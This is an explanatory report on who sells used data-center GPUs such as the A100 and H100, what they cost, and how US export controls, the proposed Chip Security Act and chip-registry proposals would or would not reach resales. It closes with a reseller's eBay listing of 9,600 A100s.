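# Who Sells Used Data-Center GPUs, and Which Sales a Notification Rule Would Reach

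## How used data-center GPUs come to be sold

A data-center GPU (graphics processing unit), or accelerator, is a server processor for AI and scientific work. Cloud companies and AI developers buy accelerators by the thousand, mostly from the American company Nvidia, to train AI models and run them for users. Many of these owners sell after some years because they want newer hardware, run out of money, or leave the business. The United States restricts where the most powerful of these chips may go, so its government has an interest in who buys them, whether new or used.

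Nvidia makes both accelerators and gaming cards, but they are different products. Its flagship gaming card, the RTX 5090, went on sale in January 2025 at around $2,000, according to NDTV Profit's *Is Nvidia RTX 5090 Scalping Bubble Bursting?*. It has its own fans and monitor sockets and fits a desktop computer. Most accelerators have neither fans nor monitor sockets and depend on the server to cool them. They also cost far more. Philpot's *Used GPUs for AI* puts the retail price of Nvidia's H100 at $25,000 to $40,000 from mid-2024 into early 2026. (Philpot is marketing director at Luxor Technology, which runs the Hashrate Index price site.) Much of an accelerator's value lies in the very fast memory beside its processor. Barkr's *GPU Resale vs Rental* (2026), a report by a firm that values loan collateral, estimates that an H200 with 141 gigabytes may resell for twice the price of an H100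 with 80, although the two run at similar clock speeds.

### Forms

The smallest unit on the used market is a PCIe card, which fits a standard expansion slot and works in many makes of server. Nvidia also makes accelerators as SXM modules, which don't fit that slot and work only on a matching baseboard, a large circuit board that usually carries eight of them. A baseboard in a chassis with ordinary processors, memory and drives makes a server, or node, and servers go into racks. Tom's Hardware's *IT vendor lists massive $60 million AI supercomputer on eBay* describes a retired cluster in which each rack holds four servers with eight A100 modules apiece, or 32 accelerators, plus three machines without accelerators that manage the rest.

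The form in which a GPU is sold determines who can use it, and therefore what it is worth. IntuitionLabs' *Used AI GPU Prices 2026* (2026), a consultancy's survey of asking prices, quotes a Reddit commenter who had seen loose A100 modules for as little as $2,500 "since most can't do anything with them". Philpot found a used baseboard with eight A100s on eBay for about $14,500, or roughly $1,800 per GPU, when a single refurbished card cost about $7,800. In what Barkr calls initial transaction data, complete eight-GPU servers sell about four times faster than single PCIe cards, because data centers buy whole servers and a single card needs a host machine.

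### Generations and prices

Three Nvidia chips recur in the cases. The A100 came out in May 2020, and Philpot dates the release of its successor, the H100, to March 2023. The newsletter article *What does a B300 cost?*, by computedesk, dates the first shipments of the B300, from the later Blackwell generation, to late 2025.

Philpot and IntuitionLabs collect sellers' asking prices. Hashrate Index's *Introducing The AI Hardware Price Index* gives the median asking price of eight-GPU servers from vendors' public price lists. Compute Exchange, a marketplace for GPU capacity, publishes "indicative ranges" of prices based on suppliers' quotes and brokers' data, and IntuitionLabs reproduces the ranges for the third quarter of 2026.

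| Hardware | Price | Kind of figure | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 40 GB, refurbished card | about $7,800 | asking price, early 2026 | Philpot |
| A100 80 GB, used | $7,000–9,500 | marketplace's indicative range, Q3 2026 | IntuitionLabs |
| A100, used | $10,000–15,000 | listings mixed with private sales data, early 2026 | Barkr |
| H100 PCIe card, used | $16,000–20,000 | marketplace's indicative range, Q3 2026 | IntuitionLabs |
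| H100 SXM module, used | $22,000–27,000 | marketplace's indicative range, Q3 2026 | IntuitionLabs |
| H100, used | $25,000–30,000 | listings mixed with private sales data, early 2026 | Barkr |
| H100 server, eight GPUs, used | $150,000–180,000 | trader's estimate, early 2026 | Philpot |
| H100 server, eight GPUs, refurbished | $246,000 | median asking price | Hashrate Index |
| B300 server, eight GPUs, new | $544,280 | median asking price | Hashrate Index |

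None of these is a verified completed sale. Barkr comes closest, since it describes units that "transact" and has private sales records, but it combines those records with public listings and does not publish the individual sales. IntuitionLabs tried to retrieve eBay's history of completed sales, but eBay blocked its automated requests.

Prices differ widely even between two pages on the same site. Philpot's figure for a used H100 server is $19,000 to $22,500 per GPU, while the refurbished one on Hashrate Index comes to $30,750. Refurbishment explains part of the difference, but by Philpot's account it adds only 15 to 25 percentage points. The rest probably reflects different dates and the gap between asking and sale prices. Philpot warns that private deals can close well below the public prices. *What a Retired H100 Is Actually Worth*, from the disposal firm HOBI, gives a lower range of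 $15,000 to $20,000 for an H100. *The Rise of Refurbished GPUs* (2026), from the reseller Standard Mobile Company, gives $2,800 to $4,500 for an A100 but doesn't explain where the range comes from.

The B300 has no used price worth quoting. Hashrate Index tracks only new B300 servers, and even new ones vary in price. Servermall's dealer page, *NVIDIA B300 GPU Servers*, lists a single machine at €738,668 before tax. By May 2026, computedesk was describing a first wave of B300 resale and rental deals at widely scattered prices, with buyers unaware of what others had paid.

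### One server, from its first owner to its second

According to Barkr, eight-GPU A100 servers installed in 2021 spent their first two years training the most advanced models, then ran finished models for users, and now handle non-urgent batch jobs. Cloud companies eventually unplug such machines while they still work. In *AI Chip Lifespans*, Mihir Kshirsagar of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) explains that this is mainly because a data center has a limited power supply and newer chips can earn several times as much from each kilowatt. The age at which machines are retired varies widely. Standard Mobile Company claims that replacement cycles have shrunk from five years to under three, but Microsoft kept servers with the V100, the A100's predecessor, in its Azure cloud until September 2025, about seven and a half years after that chip's launch.

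The company can look for a buyer itself or hire an IT asset disposition (ITAD) firm, which removes, wipes and tests retired equipment, then resells or recycles it. exIT Technologies' *Sell Your Nvidia DGX Servers & AI GPUs for Top Dollar* describes one such service. The firm's staff take the server out of the rack, load it on a pallet and drive it away. They erase the data at the customer's site or their own, and issue certificates that list what they erased by serial number. The erasure covers the drives, because an accelerator's memory empties when the power goes off. The certificate therefore need not mention the eight accelerators in the same server. It goes to the old owner, who wants proof that no customer data left the building.

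Next the firm tests the machine and grades it. "Used" hardware is sold as it came in, at the buyer's risk. "Refurbished" hardware has been tested and certified, and sometimes comes with a warranty. Refurbished hardware sells for more, which gives dealers a reason to do the testing, though a server may also need new memory and drives, and Philpot notes that both rose sharply in price from late 2025.

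The firm can then sell from its own website, on eBay or through a marketplace. Compute Exchange opened one for used A100s and H100s in July 2026. According to SiliconANGLE's *Compute Exchange opens secondary market for used Nvidia H100 and A100 GPUs* (2026), buyers submit a request and the company matches them with suppliers. The buyer of the A100 server might be a university, a smaller business or a neocloud, which is a cloud company that mainly rents out GPUs. Philpot names neoclouds as the main source of demand.

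The dealer usually loses track of the server after selling it to the university. IntuitionLabs quotes the terms of two resellers, ServerMonkey and Alta Technologies. Their warranties last from 30 days to three years, depending on the product and the customer, and both resellers make their longer warranties non-transferable. If the university resells the server, the third owner has no claim on the dealer and no reason to contact it.

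### Dealers and one-off sellers

IT asset disposition (ITAD) firms are the most visible sellers. Brokers find buyers for other people's hardware and may never own it. Bankrupt companies, including failed AI startups, sell their assets to pay their creditors. Cryptocurrency miners who bought GPUs for rendering or AI work sell them when they give up that line of business. Individuals sell single cards and boards on eBay, Reddit and hobbyist forums. Smugglers sell to buyers whom export law bars from getting the GPUs.

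A regulator can more usefully divide these sellers into dealers and one-off sellers. A dealer is anyone whose regular business is selling hardware, including ITAD firms, resellers, and brokers that own the goods between purchase and sale. A one-off seller is an owner who sells once or rarely. The distinction depends on how regularly someone sells, not how much, so a bankrupt neocloud that sells thousands of accelerators in one week is a one-off seller, while a shop that sells one A100 a month is a dealer. The two differ mostly in paperwork. A dealer has invoices, shipping records, tax registration and a reputation to protect, and unlike a liquidated startup, it will still be there next year to answer questions.

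Some sellers are hard to classify as either businesses or private individuals. NDTV Profit reports that a Canadian listed more than 20 RTX 5090s on Facebook Marketplace for up to $7,000 each and offered to meet buyers near a police station. Those are gaming cards, but a person could sell data-center accelerators the same way, and a stock of 20 identical items looks like a business whatever the seller calls it. The distinction matters because a notification rule, a duty to tell a government when a chip changes hands, could apply to dealers alone, to every owner, or only to chips abroad.

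### How large the market is

Traders describe a busy market. Philpot calls it mature, and Standard Mobile Company values the GPUs that AI upgrades displace in 2025 and 2026 at $4.2 billion, again without showing how. The traders' most carefully calculated figure is Barkr's index of resale prices, which starts at 100 in July 2024 and rose 7.65% in March 2026 to 118.2, its highest value up to then. Barkr calculates it with a hedonic regression, a statistical method that separates the part of each price due to the GPU model from the part due to the month. The index follows the monthly part, so a shift in sales towards more expensive chips does not raise it.

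That is decent evidence about prices but weak evidence about volume. A price can reach a record because few units are for sale, and Barkr itself links the March jump partly to a shrinking stock of H100s on offer. Barkr also sells valuations to lenders who accept GPUs as collateral, so it gains if lenders trust the resale market.

Kshirsagar is the main sceptic. He was answering Nvidia, whose spokesperson had pointed to the second-hand market when asked how long its chips last. If old chips keep finding buyers at good prices, owners can reasonably spread their cost over five or six years in their accounts. He thinks this fails for several reasons:

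- Nvidia's data-center revenue exceeds $115 billion a year, and the buyers of older chips form a market a fraction of that size.
- A new generation arrives every 12 to 18 months, before the previous wave has found homes.
- A buyer of used accelerators needs power, cooling and expertise, so the potential buyers are largely the same companies as the potential sellers.
- Rents had collapsed, from more than $8 an hour for an H100 at the peak to $2.10 on 17 December 2025.

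Kshirsagar expects old chips to find buyers, but at prices too low to justify the accounting. Much of the disagreement is therefore about price, and specifically about whether rents are a fair guide to resale value. Kshirsagar thinks they are, because renting gives most buyers the same thing as owning. Barkr replies that owners pay for control of the hardware and for predictable costs, and its index did rise while H100 rents fell 60 to 70 percent from their 2024 peak. Barkr's argument is stronger for buyers who need the machine on their own premises, but it is unclear how many of them there are.

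Rents have since risen, which counts against Kshirsagar. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* found that one-year H100 contracts rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 by March 2026. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* cites figures from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz showing H100 rents 35% above their January 2026 level and even A100 rents up on the year. But in November, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* reported a sudden oversupply. At least some of that surplus has a cause other than the chips' age. Stan (2026), in *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale*, cites a marketplace president who attributes a surge of B300s for sale directly to a new US rule.

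Strong rental demand also keeps chips off the resale market. SemiAnalysis reports that some H100 contracts now run to 2028 and that most rental companies have no H100s or H200s coming free. An accelerator under contract until 2028 is unlikely to reach a broker before then. Demand for old chips could therefore be strong while the number sold is modest.

The number of resales is unknown. None of these traders, appraisers and critics gives or cites an official count. IntuitionLabs quotes a market-research estimate of $28.3 billion for the whole IT asset disposition (ITAD) business in 2025, but that covers retired equipment of every kind. It also cites Amazon's annual filing for 2024, which discloses that the company retired some servers early but does not establish that those servers held GPUs or that anyone resold them.

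### Why governments care

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, runs the export controls that limit where covered chips (those powerful enough to fall under the rules) may go. Barkr tells its lenders that these controls have eliminated China as a legitimate buyer of advanced used GPUs, and advises them to lower their estimates of what a forced sale would bring in. BIS keeps widening the controls, and in November 2026 it also curbed Chinese companies' remote access to AI chips.

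Enforcement depends on knowing who has the hardware. When a server is sold new, the manufacturer or its distributor has a record of the customer, but the first resale makes that record out of date. The new owner's name may be in a dealer's files or in eBay messages, which the government does not have unless it asks for them. After another sale or two, the records needed to trace the server can be spread across private files in several countries.

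Sellers can make good money when nobody tracks where the hardware came from. Ferreira (2026) reports that Chinese sellers openly offer B300 servers, which US rules keep out of China, and ask as much as $3.4 million for one, five to six times the US price. One Shenzhen seller he describes does not know where his chips come from.

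## What a notification rule would ask, and of whom

A notification rule would give a government information about resold chips that is now scattered across private files, mainly who has each chip and who sold it to them. Some governments already require such notices for sales abroad, and researchers have proposed much broader requirements. Seemingly minor differences among the proposals determine whether a government would have any record of a bankrupt startup in Ohio selling a used A100.

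### The parts of a rule

Anyone drafting a notification rule has to settle seven matters:

- Who must report. This is usually the seller, but a rule can bind the buyer too. Two reports of one sale let the government check one against the other, at the cost of twice the paperwork.
- Which chips count. A rule can list models, set a performance threshold, or exempt owners who have fewer than a certain number.
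- What event triggers the duty. A sale is the obvious one, but loans, thefts and scrapping also change who has a chip. So, in effect, does the purchase of a whole company, although its chips keep the same legal owner.
- How soon the notice is due. Notice before a sale gives the government time to object, while notice afterwards only creates a record.
- Who receives it. In the United States this would most likely be BIS.
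- What data it contains. Serial numbers matter most for used hardware, because without them nobody can tell whether two notices concern the same chip. If a notice gives only the server's number, the trail ends when someone removes the eight accelerators and sells them one by one.
- What happens to those who don't report. Where a banned server sells in China for several times its American price, a seller can treat a modest fine as a business expense.

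### Three forms of the rule

Under an export-only rule, sellers report only chips that are sent abroad or change owners abroad. A dealer-only rule applies to dealers at home and abroad, but not to one-off sellers. Under an every-transfer rule, every owner reports every transfer.

| | Export-only | Dealer-only | Every-transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | anyone who sends chips abroad or resells them there | dealers | every owner who parts with a chip |
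| What triggers a report | export, or a change of hands in a foreign country | a dealer's sale and, in a stricter version, a dealer's purchase | any change of hands |
| Sales between two US firms | left out | included if a dealer takes part | included |
| Main gap | everything that happens before a chip leaves the country | one-off sellers dealing with each other or with foreign buyers | owners who don't know about the duty or ignore it |

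Suppose a cloud company sells an A100 server to an ITAD firm. The firm sells it to a university, which later sells it to a neocloud in Singapore. An export-only rule would require one notice, from the university. A dealer-only rule would require one from the ITAD firm, or two if dealers must also report what they buy. It would miss the sale to Singapore because a university isn't a dealer. An every-transfer rule would require a notice for each of the three sales.

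Requiring dealers to report purchases would also capture the sales of many one-off sellers, who sell to dealers because they have no customers of their own. Brokers who introduce buyers to sellers for a commission, without owning the hardware, have no purchase or sale of their own to report, so a dealer-only rule would cover them only if it named them.

### What US law controls when a chip is resold

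The Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which BIS enforces, cover three events, according to Mondaq's *New Data Center Validated End User Program Creates Pathway*, a lawyers' briefing. An export takes an item out of the United States. A reexport moves it from one foreign country to another. An in-country transfer gives it a new end user or end use within the same foreign country. Any of the three may need a licence, depending on the item, destination, recipient and purpose.

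In November 2026, BIS extended its licence requirement for covered chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for certain US-related buyers, according to the law firm Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Licences were already required for countries on three older lists, including Country Group D:5, which covers countries under a US arms embargo, such as China. *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026), by the law firm A&O Shearman, reports that BIS presumes it will refuse most applications for D:5 countries and approve those for the other two lists. BIS considers some lower-performance chips for China case by case. Shipments to Germany or Japan normally need no licence, unless something about the buyer or the use triggers one.

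BIS's authority attaches to the chip itself, whoever first exported it, so the duty follows the chip. A factory in Taiwan makes Nvidia's accelerators, but the foreign direct product rule extends the EAR to certain goods made abroad with American technology. A German company that resells an H100 to a Malaysian one therefore needs an American licence, even if it has never dealt with anyone in the United States. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the November rule likewise puts obligations on non-US companies that hold chips after export. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule's control on overseas data centers applies whether or not the holder took part in the original sale.

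Even where a notification rule legally applies, BIS can't easily fine a small trader with no American customers, bank or office. It can put the company on its Entity List, so that others need a licence to supply it. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department listed the Singapore data-center company Megaspeed and six other companies in Southeast Asia in November 2026. Listing punishes a company that expects to buy American goods again, but a trader who can open a new company next month has much less to fear.

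### What a seller has to know, and keep

Several of these controls depend on what the seller knows about the buyer's plans. In the EAR, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, and BIS can infer it when a seller deliberately avoids the facts. A dealer who notices that a small Thai buyer has no website or data center and uses a shipping agent's address has to resolve these warning signs, which BIS calls red flags, before shipping.

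The November rule made this standard stricter for sales to foreign data centers. The seller must now find out how the data center checks its own customers, including whether Chinese companies own or control any of them. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) describes a refusal to provide this information as a red flag. Holland & Knight reads the same passage more severely, as creating a presumption that the seller knows of a prohibited use.

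Holland & Knight also point to the wording of an older control, which requires a licence for exports "for an entity" headquartered in China or another D:5 country. In the introduction to its November rule, BIS maintains that this has always covered Chinese companies that buy through someone else, as well as the company that receives the goods. On this reading, a reseller who ships a used server to an address in Singapore on behalf of a buyer in Shenzhen has needed a licence all along. BIS advises companies that took a narrower view to disclose their violations voluntarily. Morrison Foerster call some of BIS's claims about past arrangements contestable, though their objection concerns rented computing power, not hardware sales.

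The EAR also require the parties to an export to keep their records for five years and produce them when BIS asks. The National Law Review reports that BIS now expects sellers to keep records of a foreign data center's customer checks as well. BIS sees these records only if it has a reason to ask for them. The November rule requires sellers to notify the buyer, rather than BIS, that a later change to a restricted use will need BIS's permission.

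### Why a sale between two US firms needs no notice

When a cloud company in Virginia sells 500 A100s to a dealer in Texas, the chips stay in the United States, so the sale is not an export. It is not a reexport or in-country transfer either, because those happen in foreign countries. The sale needs no licence, and neither company tells BIS about it. The same is true if the dealer then resells the chips to a firm in Nevada.

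The EAR forbid anyone to sell an item knowing that a violation involving it is about to occur, and that applies to a sale in Texas. If the dealer knows that the Nevada firm plans to smuggle the chips to China, the dealer commits an offence by selling. But the rule doesn't require dealers to report other sales, and enforcing it depends on proving what the dealer knew. A seller who sees no warning signs has no general duty to look for them.

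The official record of a chip usually begins when it leaves the United States. Exporters must normally file an electronic declaration naming the foreign recipient for goods worth more than $2,500, and even a cheap A100 exceeds that threshold. The declaration doesn't normally list serial numbers, so a customs officer who finds an A100 in Hong Kong can't look up which declaration covered it. A smuggler may also misdescribe the goods. A later resale from a German firm to a French one produces no American filing.

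An export-only rule would improve on current requirements mainly after the chip has gone abroad. For American firms that export openly, it would add serial numbers and perhaps earlier notice to a declaration they already file. An every-transfer rule would also cover domestic sales. It would probably need new legislation, because the EAR's licensing system covers exports, reexports and transfers within a foreign country, but not domestic sales.

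### Notices that governments already require

The United States already has an advance-notice procedure for some chip exports. Mondaq's *China Semiconductor Export Regulations, Episode V* (2024) describes a licence exception called Notified Advanced Computing, for less powerful chips that are not for use in data centers. The exporter must have a written purchase order, notify BIS through its online system and wait 25 days. BIS then tells the exporter that it may use the exception and provides a number for it. Used A100s and H100s don't qualify, but an advance-notice rule for accelerators would be familiar to a dealer who has used the procedure for weaker chips.

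Some sales must also be reported afterward. A seller can send covered chips without a licence to an American-headquartered company in Singapore, Malaysia or the other three newly restricted countries, but must then file monthly reports under a new section of the EAR, according to A&O Shearman. This is the closest American law comes to a notification rule for used accelerators, since it does not exempt second-hand goods and binds resellers as well as manufacturers. It covers only five countries and one class of buyer, and applies only when the seller relies on the licence exception. Other sales to those countries need a licence, and BIS learns who the buyer is from the application.

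BIS also used to require reports from data centers abroad under an authorisation it created in October 2024, which let approved centers receive American chips without a separate licence for each shipment. The reports gave BIS a way to check what a center held. According to the Mondaq briefing, a center could transfer its chips within the same country only to another authorised location of its own, so it could not use the authorisation to sell old servers to another company there. BIS abolished the programme, including the reports, in the November 2026 rule.

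Since July 2025, Malaysia's trade ministry has required anyone exporting, transshipping or transiting high-performance American AI chips through the country to get a permit and give the authorities at least 30 days' notice. The notice duty is based on a catch-all provision of Malaysia's Strategic Trade Act, which applies to goods not on the country's control list when the exporter knows or reasonably suspects that someone will misuse them. An exporter with no such knowledge or suspicion could argue that the provision doesn't apply.

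The Malaysian duty covers exports of used hardware to third countries, which American law handles poorly. Malaysian officials are closer than BIS to a reseller in Kuala Lumpur and can inspect the goods at the port. The duty doesn't cover a sale from one Malaysian company to another. In November 2026 the trade minister said that data centers in Malaysia will have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). These disclosures would show what was imported and perhaps, through electricity use, whether the machines are still running.

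### Which used chips are powerful enough

BIS measures a chip by its total processing performance (TPP), which is the chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers involved. If a chip handles numbers of several lengths, the highest result counts.

TPP = trillions of operations per second × length of the numbers in bits

The A100 performs 624 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, and multiplying 624 by the 8 bits gives 4,992. In October 2023 BIS set the main threshold at 4,800, so the A100 is just over it. Nvidia also advertises speeds twice as high, which assume that the chip can skip half of the numbers because they are zeros, but BIS doesn't count those speeds.

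| Chip | Calculation | TPP | Compared with 4,800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 125 × 16 | 2,000 | 0.4 times |
| A100, card or module | 624 × 8 | 4,992 | 1.04 times |
| H100, PCIe card | 1,513 × 8 | 12,104 | 2.5 times |
| H100, SXM module | 1,979 × 8 | 15,832 | 3.3 times |

The November rule caps a data center's service to Chinese and certain other companies at 12 million TPP. The Vanguard USA cites TechCrunch's estimate that this equals about 750 H100s. As a rough check, that is 16,000 TPP per chip, close to the figure for the SXM module.

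BIS has a second test for chips below the threshold, which covers those with high performance for their size. The V100 is too large and too slow to meet that test either, so the advanced-chip controls don't apply to someone selling used V100s, though they do apply to owners of the next generation.

The A100 exceeds the TPP threshold by only 4%, but raising the threshold to 5,000 would not remove it from the top category, because it also meets the second test. For chips with a TPP of at least 1,600, that test divides the TPP by the chip's area in square millimetres and sets the limit at 5.92. The A100 measures about 826 square millimetres, which gives about 6.04. If BIS relaxed both limits slightly, the A100 would leave the top category, and a notification rule defined by that category would stop covering it. BIS will have more reason to do this as A100s age and matter less to the most advanced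 AI work. The H100 exceeds both limits by far more. A rule meant to follow used chips for a decade would do better to list models or set its own threshold than to copy a number that BIS can change for other reasons.

TPP doesn't account for memory, so the 40-gigabyte and 80-gigabyte A100 have the same figure although buyers pay more for the larger one. There is also no minimum quantity, so a single A100 is covered, as is a server or baseboard that contains one. Some gaming cards, including Nvidia's RTX 4090, also exceed the 4,800 threshold. A notification rule that used the threshold alone would apply to people selling old gaming computers with these cards, unless it excluded products not meant for data centers.

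### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act is the American proposal closest to becoming law. Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, and Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, sponsor it in the House. The bill mainly aims to establish where exported chips are, using audits, company attestations or electronic location checks. Successive versions have added and removed a notification requirement, and those changes matter more for resellers than the tracking provisions that made headlines.

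*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (Huizenga, 2025), a discussion draft from August 2025, would have required anyone holding a licence or other authorisation to export, reexport or transfer covered chips to report promptly to BIS on obtaining credible information that a chip was somewhere other than the place named in the application, had gone to a different user, or had been tampered with. Because the trigger was suspicion of wrongdoing, an ordinary resale would not have required a report. A reseller who never held an authorisation would have had no duty to report, even after hearing that the chips had gone to China.

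The same draft let the Commerce Department keep a record of covered chips with their location and current end user, and require licence holders to supply information for it. The drafters hadn't settled what the record would be, and left a bracketed question in the text: "What is the record that is required to be maintained?"

By June 2026, Huizenga (2026) had offered a broader rule in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, an amendment to the House defence bill. It kept the record, including the location and end user of each chip. It extended the duty to supply information from licence holders to everyone involved with a chip that goes abroad, from its designer and maker to those who sell, guard, oversee, distribute or export it, or transfer it under a licence. The rule would cover an ITAD firm that exports. It would also cover a broker who arranges an export without owning the goods, since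 arranging a sale is a form of involvement in it.

This is close to an export-only rule, with some important differences:

- Commerce "may" keep the record and demand the information. If it never does, sellers owe nothing under this part of the Act.
- The amendment doesn't fix what a seller must send or when. Commerce could ask for a standing notice of every resale, or for a single spreadsheet.
- The duty covers chips "in-country-transferred to a foreign country", which is an odd phrase, since an in-country transfer happens inside one. Other passages have "to or within" or "to or in". Lawyers could argue over whether a sale from one Singapore company to another counts here, and that is where much of the resale abroad takes place.

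The amendment removes the licence holder's firm duty to report diversion. Instead, the final regulations "may include" a requirement to inform BIS when a security mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has stayed out of forbidden countries, after reasonable time to check or repair the mechanism. The amendment also tells Commerce to take comments on how to submit "such notifications", although it mentions no notifications before that point. The reference looks like a leftover from an earlier draft.

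Under a closing provision of the amendment, no part of the section should be read as directing Commerce to apply its requirements to covered chips in the United States. The provision doesn't prohibit Commerce from doing so, and Commerce keeps its other enforcement powers, but the amendment gives American sellers no reason to expect a domestic notification rule. The amendment also excludes chips not designed or marketed for data centers, so it wouldn't reach owners of gaming cards.

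The amendment doesn't exempt used accelerators. Within a year of enactment, Commerce would have to require a security mechanism for any covered chip that is exported, reexported or transferred within a foreign country. The requirement would apply to someone selling a four-year-old A100 in Frankfurt as well as to Nvidia. The amendment doesn't direct Commerce to require physical changes to hardware, and it accepts on-site audits as a mechanism, so an old chip could comply without new parts.

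One of the accepted mechanisms, an American company's periodic attestation that it can account for all of its chips abroad, works badly with resale. The 2025 draft required secure control over the chips and their operation, and the 2026 amendment added repair and disposal. A company that attests has to control the disposal of its old servers. Once it has sold them to an independent local dealer, its attestation can no longer cover them, and the next owner needs another mechanism.

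A breach would violate the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows up to 20 years in prison for wilful offences and a civil fine of up to twice the value of the transaction. For a used H100 server, that maximum fine is several hundred thousand dollars, which would deter sellers far more than a fixed administrative fee.

Neither the House nor the Senate had passed a final version by early December 2026. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported in November that the Senate's version of the annual defence bill already included the Act. On 4 December Bloomberg's Maggie Eastland reported that Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, had given the last approval needed to put it in the final bill. Her unnamed sources spoke of minimal changes to the Act and two related measures. Congressional leaders had not yet released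 the package, although Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century. Lau and colleagues mention revised wording circulating in November, so the final text may differ from Huizenga's June amendment on points that matter to resellers, especially who must supply information and whether a transfer inside one foreign country counts.

### Is tracking feasible?

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents chip companies including Nvidia, opposed the Act in March 2026, calling the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster has since claimed that Nvidia privately disagrees. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays his interview with MIT Technology Review, in which he described the company's reaction in technical discussions as "yeah, of course we can do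 this".

Foster's account alone would be weak evidence, because he sponsors the bill, has nothing in writing, and got no confirmation from Nvidia. But Nvidia's later announcement, on 30 November, that it would require neocloud customers outside the United States to use its location-tracking software supports his account. The announcement rebuts the claim that tracking is infeasible for new chips in the data centers of willing customers. It is weaker evidence that tracking would work for an A100 with its third owner, who has no contract with Nvidia and may never install the software.

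The objection has little force against a notification rule alone, because recording a serial number and a buyer's name needs no new technology, and a dealer who issues invoices already has most of the information. The difficulty is that a notice only records what the seller chooses to report, whereas a location check can catch a seller who lies about where a chip went. The two work best together, since filing a false notice is riskier if an inspector or a location signal can contradict it.

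Rehman (2026), who wants the Act to be tougher, objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the version the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March calls only for "periodic" inspections, which may give owners time to move chips in or out before the auditors arrive. Rehman disclaims any legal experience, and the wording would let Commerce order surprise visits. But the worry is sound for resale, because an owner who has quietly sold 50 accelerators could borrow 50 for a scheduled count, and only a check of serial numbers would expose it.

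### Registries and notice of every resale

*Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023), a working paper by Tim Fist and Erich Grunewald for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, recommends a chip registry that would cover much more than exports. It would record who has each chip, when it changes hands, and when its owner takes it out of service. Without decommissioning records, the registry would keep listing chips that no longer exist, and a smuggler could explain a missing chip by claiming to have scrapped it.

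Sastry and colleagues, in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), suggested having chip producers, sellers and resellers report transfers. For used hardware, this resembles a dealer-only rule if "reseller" means a business, but it is an every-transfer rule if the word means anyone who sells a chip they bought. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, more clearly calls for governments to be notified of every resale.

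None of those three is mainly concerned with small owners. A draft international agreement by Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2025) does set a minimum, and would place clusters stronger than 16 H100s under monitoring. By TPP, 16 H100 modules equal about 51 A100s. A laboratory with six eight-GPU A100 servers would stay below that threshold, and so would anyone selling a single card. The threshold suits the agreement's purpose of preventing the training of dangerous AI systems, which takes many chips in one place. It suits export enforcement less well, because someone can assemble a large cluster abroad from many small purchases.

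The case for requiring notice of every resale is that BIS could trace a smuggled GPU directly to its last lawful owner. Suppose BIS has the serial number of a smuggled H100. Under an export-only rule, it would know the manufacturer and perhaps the first customer, but none of the American owners in between, one of whom sold to the smuggler. It would have to ask each owner in turn, and the search would end at the first company that had closed or kept no files.

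However, most of the notices would concern lawful sales between American companies, and BIS would have to store and protect a list of who owns computing power throughout the country. One-off sellers are also the least likely to know about the duty. Exempting sales below a minimum number of chips would spare many of them, but those sales would never appear in the record. A dealer-only rule that includes purchases would avoid much of this burden because dealers already keep invoices, but it would still miss direct sales between owners.

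## A reseller lists a retired cluster of 9,600 GPUs

In late October 2026, Core 4 Solutions, a hardware reseller in Minnesota, offered 300 racks of used servers on eBay for $59.7 million. The racks contained 9,600 A100s. News sites in several countries covered the offer, partly because eBay's shipping menu included overnight delivery for $50. The listing ended on 28 October. The coverage does not identify the company that had used the machines or any buyer.

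### What Core 4 offered

The quantities are consistent with each other. Each rack has four compute nodes with eight accelerators each, so 300 racks hold 9,600 accelerators. Each rack also has three management nodes, and all seven nodes have two AMD processors each, so there are 14 processors in a rack and 4,200 in the cluster.

The asking price works out to about $6,220 per A100, but it also covers the processors, about 1.4 petabytes of memory and, according to the French technology site Clubic, eight fast network cards in every compute node. Tom's Hardware valued the A100s alone at roughly $24 million, or $2,500 each, which matches the cheapest prices for loose A100 modules. Adding $3 million for the processors and $1.1 million for the memory brings the total to $28.1 million, less than half the asking price.

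Tom's Hardware still thought the price reasonable, because its estimate left out the racks, cooling, power supplies and network cards. Those parts seem unlikely to be worth another $31.6 million second-hand. Some of the difference may be a premium for getting 1,200 matching servers in one lot, which Soha's Vietnamese report *Cụm máy tính AI gần 1.550 tỷ đồng được rao bán* describes as the attraction for a buyer. Some was probably room to bargain, since Mint reports that Core 4 invited offers below the full price.

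Core 4 Solutions has also advertised a smaller cluster at a higher price per GPU. Its listing, *240x NVIDIA A100 80GB Liquid OCP Cluster*, offers 240 refurbished A100s in three racks for $2,599,999, or about $10,800 each. These GPUs have twice the memory of the A100s on eBay, and the price includes switches, cables, a liquid-cooling unit and a one-year warranty.

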